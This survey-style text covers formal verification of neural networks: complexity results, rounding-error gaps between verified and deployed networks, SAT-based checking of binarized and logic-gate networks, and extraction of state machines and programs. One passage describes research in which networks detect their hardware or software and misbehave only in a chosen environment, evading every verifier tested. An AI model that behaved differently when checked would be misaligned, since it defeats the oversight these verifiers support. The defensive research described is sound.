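Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop. A program with unlimited memory can keep entering new states forever, so watching it run may never answer the question. But a system with finitely many states and a fixed rule must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it repeats the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore determine whether the system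 stops by following it until one of these happens.

Transformers show the same contrast. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that accept or reject texts of any length. Whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is undecidable with exact arithmetic, and also when the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, the question is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard in general. NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case.

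Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that checking is even harder for an idealized transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so a checker may need memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. They built small transformers that count to very large numbers. As a parameter *n* grows, the size of the transformer grows only polynomially, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> symbols. At *n* = 10 that is a number with more than 300 digits, so testing would never find such a text.

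Real models have a maximum text length, which rules out such inputs. This limit makes the question decidable whatever arithmetic the model uses. If the maximum length itself counts toward the size of the problem, the question is again in NP. Since ordinary networks are already finite, adding a codebook doesn't make any undecidable question decidable.

### Proofs about the network that actually runs

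Discreteness does help with a more practical problem, rounding error. Many verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after nearly every step. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that, as a result, a proof can fail to hold for the deployed network. Jia and Rinard used a verifier that certifies that no tiny change to an image will alter the network's classification. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, used the verifier to find the altered version closest to being misclassified, and added minute random changes to that version. They tested 64 images with five ways of running the same calculation on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an altered image that the running network misclassified,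 although the verifier had certified that this could not happen.

The order of operations also matters. In a common number format, a computer that adds 1 to 2<sup>53</sup> and then subtracts 2<sup>53</sup> gets 0, because the format has no room for the 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that detect the hardware or software they are running on and misbehave only in a chosen environment. Every verifier tested in the paper missed the misbehavior. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

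Jia and Rinard suggest quantizing the calculation so that the verifier and the network agree exactly. If all weights and values passed between units are multiples of 0.5, every sum of their products is a multiple of 0.25. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.25 then gives the exact result, whatever the order of operations, as long as the machine's error stays below 0.125.

A codebook alone does not achieve this. Small errors don't change which code the network picks when a vector is clearly closest to one code, but near a boundary between two codes, a rounding error can. In the four-code example from the first section, this can happen near the vector (0.9, 0.5), which is equally far from code 2 and code 3. To prevent it, designers have to make the arithmetic that selects the code exact, or prove that no allowed input brings the network too close to a boundary.

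### State explosion

Even with exact arithmetic, a checker may face too many states. The exhaustive search through the traffic lights' combinations was an example of *model checking*, which in its basic form takes time proportional to the number of states. Suppose a network has ten positions, each holding one of 1,024 codes. Since 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>, the number of joint states is

$$(2^{10})^{10} = 2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

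A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to check every state of ten positions that each hold one of 1,024 symbols. An eleventh position would multiply this time by 1,024. The number of states grows the same way in computer hardware. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, writes that a modern model checker easily handles ten one-bit memory cells, which have 1,024 states, but a single small cache in a processor has hundreds of thousands of these cells. He calls state explosion the main problem in formal verification, still unsolved but much less severe than it was forty years earlier.

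Checkers have made progress by exploiting structure. Suppose the specification is that no position ever enters a forbidden code. If each position's next code depends only on its current one, a checker can treat the positions separately and go through 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 cases. If each position also depends on one neighbour, there are 1,024 × 1,024 combinations per position, or about ten million in all. If all ten positions follow the same rule, the checker can go through those combinations just once, or about a million cases. The specification is proved if the starting codes are allowed and no combination of allowed codes leads to a forbidden one.

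Symmetry between the parts can also help. *Model Repair via Symmetry (2022)* describes how a checker can merge states that differ only in which process is doing what, as long as both the system and the specification treat the processes alike. But with ten interchangeable positions, merging reduces the number of states by a factor of at most 3.6 million (the number of ways to order ten things). More than 10<sup>23</sup> states remain, so a network with this many codes also needs limited connections to be checkable.

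Results on graph neural networks illustrate how much a network's connections affect the difficulty of checking it. These networks process data such as a power grid, and each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) proves the result in its title. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025), every node also receives a summary of the whole graph, and deciding whether any graph makes the network give a certain answer becomes NEXPTIME-complete. The numbers are equally discrete in both versions, and the summary adds little computation when the network runs.

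Forcing a transformer's states into a codebook doesn't create such structure, because attention still lets each new code depend on all the codes before it. Designers would have to restrict the connections, as with the layer that receives only the agent's slot.

### What worst-case results leave open

An NP-completeness proof shows that some networks are hard to check, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, but it doesn't show that trained networks are among them. The networks in these proofs encode logical puzzles or giant counters designed to be difficult. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether training can find compact transformers that encode such counters. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode them and may be easier to verify. The paper by Henzinger and colleagues that contains the PSPACE proof also presents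 a verifier up to a thousand times faster than existing tools.

The results also apply only to algorithms that always give an answer and are always right. A verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" can be much faster, but it will fail to certify some safe networks. A complexity class describes how the required computation grows with network size, so it can't predict how long a particular network will take to check. A discrete network and a continuous one could take vastly different amounts of time to check, even if both verification problems are in the same class.

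## Experiments that formally check networks made of bits

Researchers have also measured how long it takes to check particular networks. Networks that compute entirely with bits are the easiest to start with, because a SAT solver can work on them directly.

### Neurons that count and units that are gates

In a binarized network, every neuron outputs a single bit and every weight is +1 or −1. Take a neuron with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, weights +1, −1 and +1, and a bias (a constant added to the total) of −1. Its output *y* is 1 if

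$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1 \ge 0$$

and 0 otherwise. Since "not *x*₂" equals 1 − *x*₂, the condition is the same as

$$x_1 + (\text{not } x_2) + x_3 \ge 2$$

So *y* is 1 when at least two of three statements are true: *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0, *x*₃ is 1. Every binarized neuron is a counting rule of this kind. Training still uses continuous numbers and the straight-through estimator, and a finished neuron often rescales its total by constants such as 0.8. The formula doesn't need these fractions because a count is a whole number. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 if at least 1.065 of its three inputs are on, which means at least two.

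After training, a logic gate network is made of units that each take two bits and apply one gate, such as AND, OR or XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1), with no weights. Two bits have four combinations, and a gate can give 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible gates. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains how to train these networks with a method that Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022. During training, the bits become numbers between 0 and 1 and the gates become smooth formulas, so "*a* AND *b*" becomes *a* × *b*. Each unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates' outputs. With inputs 0.9 and 0.5, AND gives 0.45 and OR gives 0.95, so a unit that is 70% AND and 30% OR outputs 0.6. Training adjusts the percentages, and at the end each unit keeps only its most probable gate, in this case AND.

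### From a network to an unsatisfiable formula

SAT solvers work on clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". The counting neuron above becomes six clauses. If *y* is 1, at least two of the three statements are true, so any pair of them includes a true one. This gives three clauses:

- not *y*, or *x*₁, or not *x*₂
- not *y*, or *x*₁, or *x*₃
- not *y*, or not *x*₂, or *x*₃

The other three clauses force *y* to be 1 when two of the statements are true. One of them is "not *x*₁, or *x*₂, or *y*".

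If an AND gate then combines *y* with a fourth input, *x*₄, to produce the network's output *z*, the gate becomes the clauses "not *z*, or *y*", "not *z*, or *x*₄" and "*z*, or not *y*, or not *x*₄".

The specification is that *z* is never 1 when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1. To prove it, a verifier adds the description of a bad input to the clauses: *x*₁ is 0, *x*₂ is 1 and *z* is 1. The solver can then reason as follows:

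1. Since *z* is 1, the clause "not *z*, or *y*" makes *y* 1.
2. Since *y* is 1, the clause "not *y*, or *x*₁, or not *x*₂" requires *x*₁ to be 1 or *x*₂ to be 0.
3. Neither is the case, so no assignment satisfies the formula and no bad input exists.

The proof doesn't use *x*₃ or *x*₄, so it covers all four combinations of their values without the solver having to try any. If the specification had left out the condition on *x*₂, the solver would have found a bad input: *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 0, *x*₃ = 1, *x*₄ = 1.

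Neurons in real networks have many more inputs. Written out in the same way, "at least 50 of 100" would take about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> clauses. More compact translations add helper variables, but Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that even these can produce millions of variables and clauses for a network of a few hundred neurons. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the general problem remains NP-complete for binarized networks.

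### Binarized networks that are quick to check

At first, binarized networks took longer to check than continuous ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, sped up checking by changing both the solver and the networks. Their solver keeps a running tally for each neuron instead of translating counting rules into clauses, and as soon as enough inputs are settled, it fills in the rest. For example, if a neuron needs two true statements out of three and two are already false, its output must be 0. Keeping tallies made the solver more than 100 times faster than an unmodified one.

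Changes to training sometimes made an even bigger difference. Jia and Rinard compared two ways of removing connections, by setting their weights to zero, in small networks that read handwritten digits. Both methods removed more than 80% of the connections, but the first left the early layers dense, while the second thinned nearly all layers evenly. Checking an image took an average of 756 seconds with the first method and 0.002 seconds with the second, and accuracy was almost the same.

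In a larger network, they penalized neurons that needed a high count to turn on. The average threshold fell from 148 to 2.7. Checks had taken 41 minutes on average, with some stopped at the one-hour limit. With the penalty, checks took 0.005 seconds. Accuracy on digits fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 54% to 35%. All these networks were equally binary, so the differences in checking time must come from their connections and thresholds.

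Jia and Rinard also compared their system with a leading exact verifier for continuous networks with the same layout. Both systems checked whether any small change to an image would alter its classification. Jia and Rinard's system was 338 to 2,441 times faster, but the binarized networks were often less accurate. In one test on colour photographs, the larger binarized network classified 47% correctly and was provably robust on 30%, compared with 61% and 41% for the continuous network. The binarized network did better on digits when larger changes were allowed. It was provably robust on 78% of images, compared with 60% for the continuous network, partly because the other verifier ran out of time on 24%. The new solver and special training also contributed to the speedup, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binarization.

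### Proofs that a second program can check

A solver with a bug could wrongly report that no bad input exists. Yang and colleagues therefore built their solver to record its reasoning as a certificate, a list of steps like those in the short proof above, and a separate program checks every step. They also formally verified the checking program, down to its machine code.

The certificates soon exposed a bug in Yang and colleagues' own solver. When a neuron's output was 0, the solver restated the counting rule in terms of the opposite inputs but kept tracking the original ones, which led to false conclusions. They report that the bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing.

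They tested the system on 960 questions about networks that read digits in black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons and 6,280 parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons and 51,410 parameters. Each question was whether flipping up to five pixels could change the network's answer. It could in 835 cases, and the other 125 required a proof that it could not.

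Since most of the networks failed, Yang and colleagues also estimated the number of bad inputs in each case. Their program adds random constraints, each ruling out about half the remaining bad inputs, until few enough are left to list. If 12 remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 12 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 12,288. With the settings they used, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

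| Question | Certified by Yang and colleagues | Certified by the best earlier method | Average speedup where both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there no bad input? (125 cases) | 124 (99%) | 77 (62%) | 9 times |
| About how many bad inputs are there? (960 cases) | 827 (86%) | 41 (4%) | 218 times |

These results make certified checking practical for small binarized networks, but each question involved at most about 75 million images, few enough for a computer to run the network on every one. Solvers are more useful when there are too many inputs to try. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, which introduced the benchmark, also covers questions about fairness and hidden triggers over as many as 2<sup>96</sup> inputs. Its tool estimated the counts for 95% of those questions within 24 hours, but didn't produce certificates.

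### Fairness for every pair of people

The robustness questions concern small changes to one image at a time. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked properties that cover every possible pair of inputs. They trained logic gate networks on five tables of personal data, including credit, income and law school records. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, or 150 to 900 in total.

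One property was global fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, get the same prediction if the network is confident enough about one of them. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and the solver looks for a pair with different predictions. Each possible prediction has its own group of output gates, and the network's confidence is the share of active output gates that belong to the winning group. If 60 of 80 active gates belong to the "good credit" group, the confidence is 75%. Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest confidence above which no unfair pair exists. They checked global robustness the same way, except that the two inputs could differ only slightly, and only in their numerical entries.

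With a limit of eight hours per network, the fairness search succeeded on every dataset except German Credit, where it failed for networks with more than 100 gates per layer. German Credit has the fewest records but the most columns (16, compared with seven to nine in the others). On an income dataset, enlarging the output layer slowed the solver considerably, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect.

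Some of the robustness guarantees applied to nobody, because no input could reach the required confidence. This happened for the larger differences allowed on one income dataset. The other guarantees cover only people about whom the network is confident enough.

Kresse and colleagues left complex images to future work, and logic gate networks for images are far larger. *LILogic Net* (2025) describes networks of 8,000 to 256,000 gates for classifying small colour photographs. One of the 8,000-gate networks classified only 52% of them correctly.

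### Larger continuous networks, less certain verdicts

Verifiers for continuous networks can handle much bigger models. The best ones rely on bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit can take. If *a* is between 0.8 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 0.3, then ReLU(*a* − *b*) is between 0.5 and 1. The verifier calculates these ranges layer by layer, and if the final ranges exclude every forbidden output, the specification holds. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as one where a certain unit is on and one where it is off, and recalculates the ranges for each.

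Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 such tools and their rivals performed. One set of 200 specifications concerned image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, at least 48 times as many as the largest network in the certified tests. The winning tool proved 127 of these specifications and found inputs that violated another 33. Another set concerned two image-classifying transformers, which their designers had kept small because transformers are harder to verify. Each had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

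Eight of the 13 tools at least once returned a wrong verdict or failed to back up a claim with a valid bad input. The winner did so once, and an unfinished tool did so 955 times. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false verdict of "no bad input exists" only if another tool finds such an input. They would miss an error that all the tools share.

Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require proofs from verification tools, but according to Yang and colleagues, no fully verified proof checker exists yet for ordinary neural network verifiers. Networks made of bits have an advantage because SAT solver developers have worked on certificates for years and because counting with whole numbers avoids rounding errors, but the certified results so far cover far smaller networks.

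### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Understanding how a continuous network works can also make it easier to check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention layer and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations.

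Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models find the largest number. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the model copies whatever it attends to. They used this to write shorter proofs. One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a model is right on a sequence if it is right on simpler sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. This proof takes about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95%.

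Proofs that use the whole mechanism take only about 2<sup>21</sup> operations, but the best of them guarantees 70%. That figure depends partly on a trick that uses knowledge of which quantities inside the model barely change from one input to another. Without the trick, the guarantee falls to 35%. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was also tighter for models that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network.

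The method handled small errors poorly. The attention weights depend on a product of several matrices, and each matrix is close to a much simpler one. But a proof that replaces all of them with the simpler versions has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that errors will build up in the same way across the layers of larger networks, and that there will often be no short explanation of why they cancel out.

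Their guarantee is also weaker than a proof that no bad input exists. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% could be wrong on one input in twenty, and the proof doesn't identify which. Gross and colleagues made proofs millions of times shorter without making the model's internal states discrete, while some of Jia and Rinard's fully binary networks took more than an hour per image to check. This suggests that having a structure the checker can use matters more than being discrete. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared a discrete network with a continuous one whose structure was equally well understood.

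### The bits between input and output

The specifications in these experiments describe only a network's inputs and outputs, not intermediate bits such as *y* in the small example. Suppose an engineer replaces *y* with its opposite and changes the AND gate to match, so that it outputs 1 when the new bit is 0 and *x*₄ is 1. The network's output is still the same for every input, so it satisfies the same specifications, although the bit now means the reverse. A proof that the network meets these specifications therefore gives no information about what the bit stands for.

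*Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) calls a finished logic gate network "fully transparent", which is true in the sense that anyone can look up each gate and its two inputs. But Kresse and colleagues wired their gates at random before training, and looking up all 900 would not show whether a given gate stands for "high income", a mixture of features or nothing in particular.

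A verifier can check statements about intermediate bits because each bit is a variable in the formula. It could easily prove that *y* is 1 whenever *x*₁ and *x*₃ are. But proving that a bit in a driving system means "pedestrian" would require a formula specifying which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one.

The three-step proof about *z* was sound, but it was the solver's reasoning about the network. The network itself only computed a count and an AND. Checking whether each intermediate state in a chain of reasoning inside the network justifies the next would also require knowing what the states mean and which inferences between them are valid.

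## Networks converted into finite-state machines and programs

Researchers can convert a network into something engineers already know how to check, such as a finite-state machine or an ordinary computer program, and check that instead. A finite-state machine has finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them, like the traffic lights in the first section. Proving something about the converted version can be quite easy, but the proof applies to the original network only if the conversion preserved its behaviour. Conversion methods differ a lot in how well they ensure this.

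### A discrete memory for recurrent networks

Since the early 1990s, researchers have extracted finite-state machines from neural networks, mostly recurrent ones. A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and updates a memory vector after each piece. To recognize strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of each digit, it only needs to remember whether each count so far is even or odd. A finite-state machine can do this with four states, while a trained network stores the same information in a vector of continuous numbers.

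Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced a method for recovering the machine from the vector. They train an ordinary recurrent network, run it and record its memory vectors. Then they train another network to pass each vector through a bottleneck and rebuild it on the other side. Each unit in the bottleneck can output only −1, 0 or 1. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, which makes it hard for a unit to settle on 0. Koul and colleagues therefore use

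$$\varphi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

whose slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Finally, they insert the bottleneck into the original network, so that its memory has to pass through the bottleneck at every step, and retrain the network if its behaviour has changed. For video games, a second bottleneck makes the network's view of the screen discrete as well.

A bottleneck of 64 three-valued units has 3<sup>64</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>30</sup>) possible states, but a network may visit only a few hundred of them. Koul and colleagues run the finished network and record in a table which state follows each combination of state and observation. A standard algorithm then merges states that lead to the same actions whatever observations follow. For the game Pong, this reduced 373 states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and the resulting machine still played perfectly.

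The method also recovered the smallest possible machine for six of seven standard test languages, including the four-state machine for even counts. Finding that machine took 16 bottleneck units. With 8 units, the method produced a 115-state machine that was right only 96% of the time.

The extracted machines can show how a network uses its memory. In Pong, the next state depends only on the current observation, so the network does not use its memory. In Bowling, the network does not use the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves that ends in a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play. But Koul and colleagues had not worked out what the states stand for in games like Breakout, where the network uses both its memory and the screen. They also failed to train good discrete networks for these games from scratch, so they had to train a continuous network on each game first.

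### Model checking a controller nobody has interpreted

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, used the same kind of bottleneck to obtain controllers they could verify. A bottleneck of *B* units gives a controller at most 3<sup>B</sup> discrete memory states, called nodes. For each node and observation, the controller specifies the next node and the probability of each action.

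The controller alone is not enough to prove anything useful, because whether its actions are good or bad depends on the environment. Carr and colleagues therefore combine it with a model of the environment, which lists the places the agent can be, what it can observe there and where each action may lead. Each pair of a place and a memory node then has fixed probabilities of leading to other pairs. A model checker solves a set of linear equations to find the probability of eventually reaching the goal from each pair.

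In their example, three places look identical to the agent, and the specification requires the agent to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. The following layout gives the figures they report. The agent starts at A. Going up from A leads to B with probability 2/3 and to C with probability 1/3, while going down leads to a dead end. At B, going down leads to the goal and going up leads to the dead end. At C, either direction leads to the goal.

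A controller with one memory node has to behave the same way in all three places. If it always goes up, it fails at B and succeeds at C, so its chance of success from A is

$$P_A = \tfrac{2}{3}P_B + \tfrac{1}{3}P_C = \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Choosing at random hardly helps. In this layout, the best random policy goes up three times out of four and succeeds with probability 0.375. A two-node controller can go up in node 0, switch to node 1 and then go down. It reaches the goal from both B and C, so it always succeeds.

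When a controller fails the check, the model checker identifies the pairs that cause the failure, here A and B with node 0. Carr and colleagues then examine the controller's choices in those pairs. If the choices are almost random, the network probably needs more training there. If the controller chooses firmly but wrongly, as the one that always goes up does, they add memory.

The largest test had 160,000 environment states and a controller with nine nodes, which gives at most 1.44 million state-node pairs. The controller reached its target without hitting an obstacle with probability 0.98. An established tool for such problems ran out of memory on a version with only 625 environment states. The small number of nodes matters because each extra bottleneck unit can triple it, and there would soon be too many pairs to check.

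These checks succeeded without anyone interpreting the nodes, because the specification is about obstacles and targets, which are part of the environment model. Node 5 could stand for "obstacle on the left" or for nothing a person could name, and the result would be the same. Interpretation would matter if the specification were about the controller's reasons, for example that it turns left only when it has detected an obstacle on the right.

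The guarantee depends on the environment model. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) relax the assumption that the model's probabilities are known exactly. They let each probability lie anywhere in a range and calculate how well an extracted controller does in the worst case. If the chance of landing at C is known only to be between 0.2 and 0.4, the controller that always goes up succeeds with probability at least 0.2. They point out that the expected performance of the recurrent network itself can only be estimated by simulation, so the discrete memory makes this worst-case calculation possible. But an environment model can also leave out something important, and using ranges of probabilities does not correct for that.

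### From memory vectors to Python

A reader can check a table of states but often learns little from it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated converting states into readable code. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks that process lists of bits or whole numbers. It first searches for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a batch of test examples.

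The weights of this network usually still look random because the coordinates of its memory are arbitrary, like those of a transformer's residual stream. MIPS looks for coordinates in which the numbers in memory affect each other as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This can make the final code much easier to understand. To add up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS wrote a program that keeps the five numbers in separate variables and adds them. Without the simplification, it wrote one that updates five variables using constants such as 190, 472 and 480. Both programs are exact, but few readers could tell what the second computes.

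MIPS then looks for discrete structure in the memory vectors. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded vectors formed four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as the four possible values of two bits. It tries all 4! = 24 ways of matching clusters to pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Three bits would allow 40,320 assignments and four bits about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so this search is only practical for very small memories.

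If the memory holds whole numbers instead, the vectors lie on a regular grid. In one dimension, for example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 turns them into 1, 2, 4 and 5. For vectors with more dimensions, MIPS uses a generalized version of the greatest common divisor algorithm.

The last step is to find formulas. MIPS makes a table of how the bits or whole numbers change with each input, searches for a short formula that reproduces it, and puts the formula into a Python program. For binary addition, where *x* and *y* are the next digits of the two numbers, it found:

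- new digit = carry XOR *x* XOR *y*
- new carry = 1 if carry + *x* + *y* is at least 2, and 0 otherwise

The two bits in the network's memory are the output digit and the carry of ordinary column addition. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts from the right. The digits 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry of 1. The digits 1 and 0, with the carry, again give 0 and a carry of 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the result is 100, or 4.

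MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so in all 30 failures MIPS could not extract a program from a network that had learned the task. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. It found the rule for running totals modulo 3 (the remainder after dividing the total by 3) but failed for moduli 4 to 8.

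Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes. In some networks, the memory is close to a finite-state machine but noisy, so a few entries in the table are wrong and no short formula fits, though a person could often still guess the rule. Other networks are not finite-state machines in any useful sense. Those that find the most frequent number in a list, for example, track information in continuous quantities, even though their inputs and outputs are discrete.

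### Transformers designed to become programs

Some researchers avoid messy memories by restricting the network before training. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that a fixed procedure can translate into Python. Its residual stream is a list of separate variables, each with a small number of possible values. Each attention head or MLP reads a few of these variables and writes its result to a new one, so signals never overlap. An attention head copies a value from exactly one position instead of averaging over many, and most MLPs amount to lookup tables with two inputs.

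Training determines which variables each part reads and what the tables contain. As in logic gate networks, each choice starts as a blend of the options and ends as a single option. A similar method failed for van den Oord and colleagues, but this one worked, at least on small problems.

In one task, the network reads alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, and has to output the number that followed the final letter earlier in the sequence. The trained network does this with two attention heads. One head copies the previous symbol to each position, so the position holding "1" also stores "a". The other head takes the final "a", finds the position that stores an "a" and outputs the symbol there, which is 1. The Python version of the network contains these two rules and was right on every test example.

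The best programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven harder tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols. On the other two, they reached 98.4% on a task involving letter counts and 75.7% on listing symbols by frequency. Accuracy fell for longer inputs, and in the hardest setting the programs scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame training, because for many tasks they can hand-write a program of the same kind that is always correct, but training does not find it.

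Training can produce strange programs. One that sorts up to eight symbols runs to about 300 lines, not counting the numerical weights it uses for its final choice. One of its attention heads searches the input for a 1 at early positions and for a 4 at most of the later ones. Finding one makes the network more likely to output that symbol in certain places. The program combines many such rules of thumb. It was right more than 99% of the time, but an exact translation preserves the network's mistakes, so a verifier checking whether it always sorts correctly would find a counterexample.

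Friedman and colleagues doubt that such programs are always easier to understand than the original network. A reader can trace where each value comes from and use an ordinary debugger, but they concede that the code can be "complicated and non-intuitive", and suggest reading larger programs as collections of separate features rather than as one algorithm. They trained a program to find names of people, places and organizations in news articles, and it slightly outperformed a standard transformer of comparable size. One of its variables assigns the same value to "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", and the Python code labels that value V03, which gives no indication of what the words have in common.

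Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for shorter programs in *Weights to Code*. Their Discrete Transformer also has a residual stream of separate variables, but these hold continuous numbers. Only the wiring is discrete, meaning which variables each part reads and which position an attention head copies from. Each small MLP normally reads two numbers and outputs one.

To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues run the trained network on a set of examples. They test whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as always copying from one position back or copying the largest of the last few values. They approximate each MLP with a formula found by an automated search and drop variables that barely affect the output.

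One task was to output the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With *x* for the current bit and *p* for the previous one, the extracted program computes

$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,p$$

Two attention heads had both learned to copy the previous bit, and the formula combines their contributions. Since there are only four possible inputs, a reader can check the program completely:

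| *x* | *p* | *v* | Output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

Multiplying out the formula gives almost exactly *x* + *p* − 2*xp*, a standard arithmetic expression for parity. The variable *v* does not correspond to any step in the usual definition, but this does not hinder a proof because *v* is part of an explicit formula.

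The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous quantities (such as the height of a falling object), which MIPS cannot handle. Accuracy was 0.99 for binary addition and 0.98 for checking whether parentheses are balanced, but only 0.67 for dividing a binary number by 3 and 0.02 for simulating a particle in a magnetic field. The last two scores were probably low because the networks had not learned the tasks, not because the extraction failed. The average squared error in training was 0.22 for division and 112 for the magnetic field, compared with less than 0.03 for every other task.

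MIPS's recurrent networks did learn both, which suggests that the restrictions make some tasks harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues note that a task may need more layers as the input gets longer if the network has to pass information from step to step. Long division is such a task, because each digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the digits before it. The number of inputs per MLP also matters. A small model failed to learn the parity of three bits when each MLP read two numbers, but learned it almost perfectly when each read three. A designer who doesn't know the rule in advance has to guess how many inputs each MLP needs.

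### Networks that carry out a known algorithm

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) offers the strongest guarantee among these projects. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks to run textbook algorithms on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. One of these is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from a starting node to all the others.

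Every node and edge is in one of a fixed list of states, which the network updates in steps. At each step, a node receives a message from a single neighbour. With ordinary attention, it would receive a weighted average over all its neighbours. On a large graph, each neighbour's weight would shrink, producing averages unlike any in training.

Distances can be any number, so a finite list of states cannot represent them all. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova keep such numbers outside the states. The network can use them only to choose between options that its states rank equally, for example by taking the shortest of several roads. The states also determine when to copy a number, increase it by one or add it to another. If one road is 4.5 km long and the next is 2.3 km, the network only has to select addition. Ordinary arithmetic then gives 6.8 km, so the network does not need to learn how to add.

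This design makes it feasible to prove that a trained network is correct on graphs of any size. Suppose there are five node states and one attention head. A node's next state depends only on its own state and that of the neighbour it receives a message from, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, whether the graph has 16 nodes or a million. A checker can compare the result of each combination with the algorithm's rule. It must also check how the network ranks possible neighbours and updates edges, which depends on the same short lists of states. The number of cases stays small because the designers restricted the connections as well as the states.

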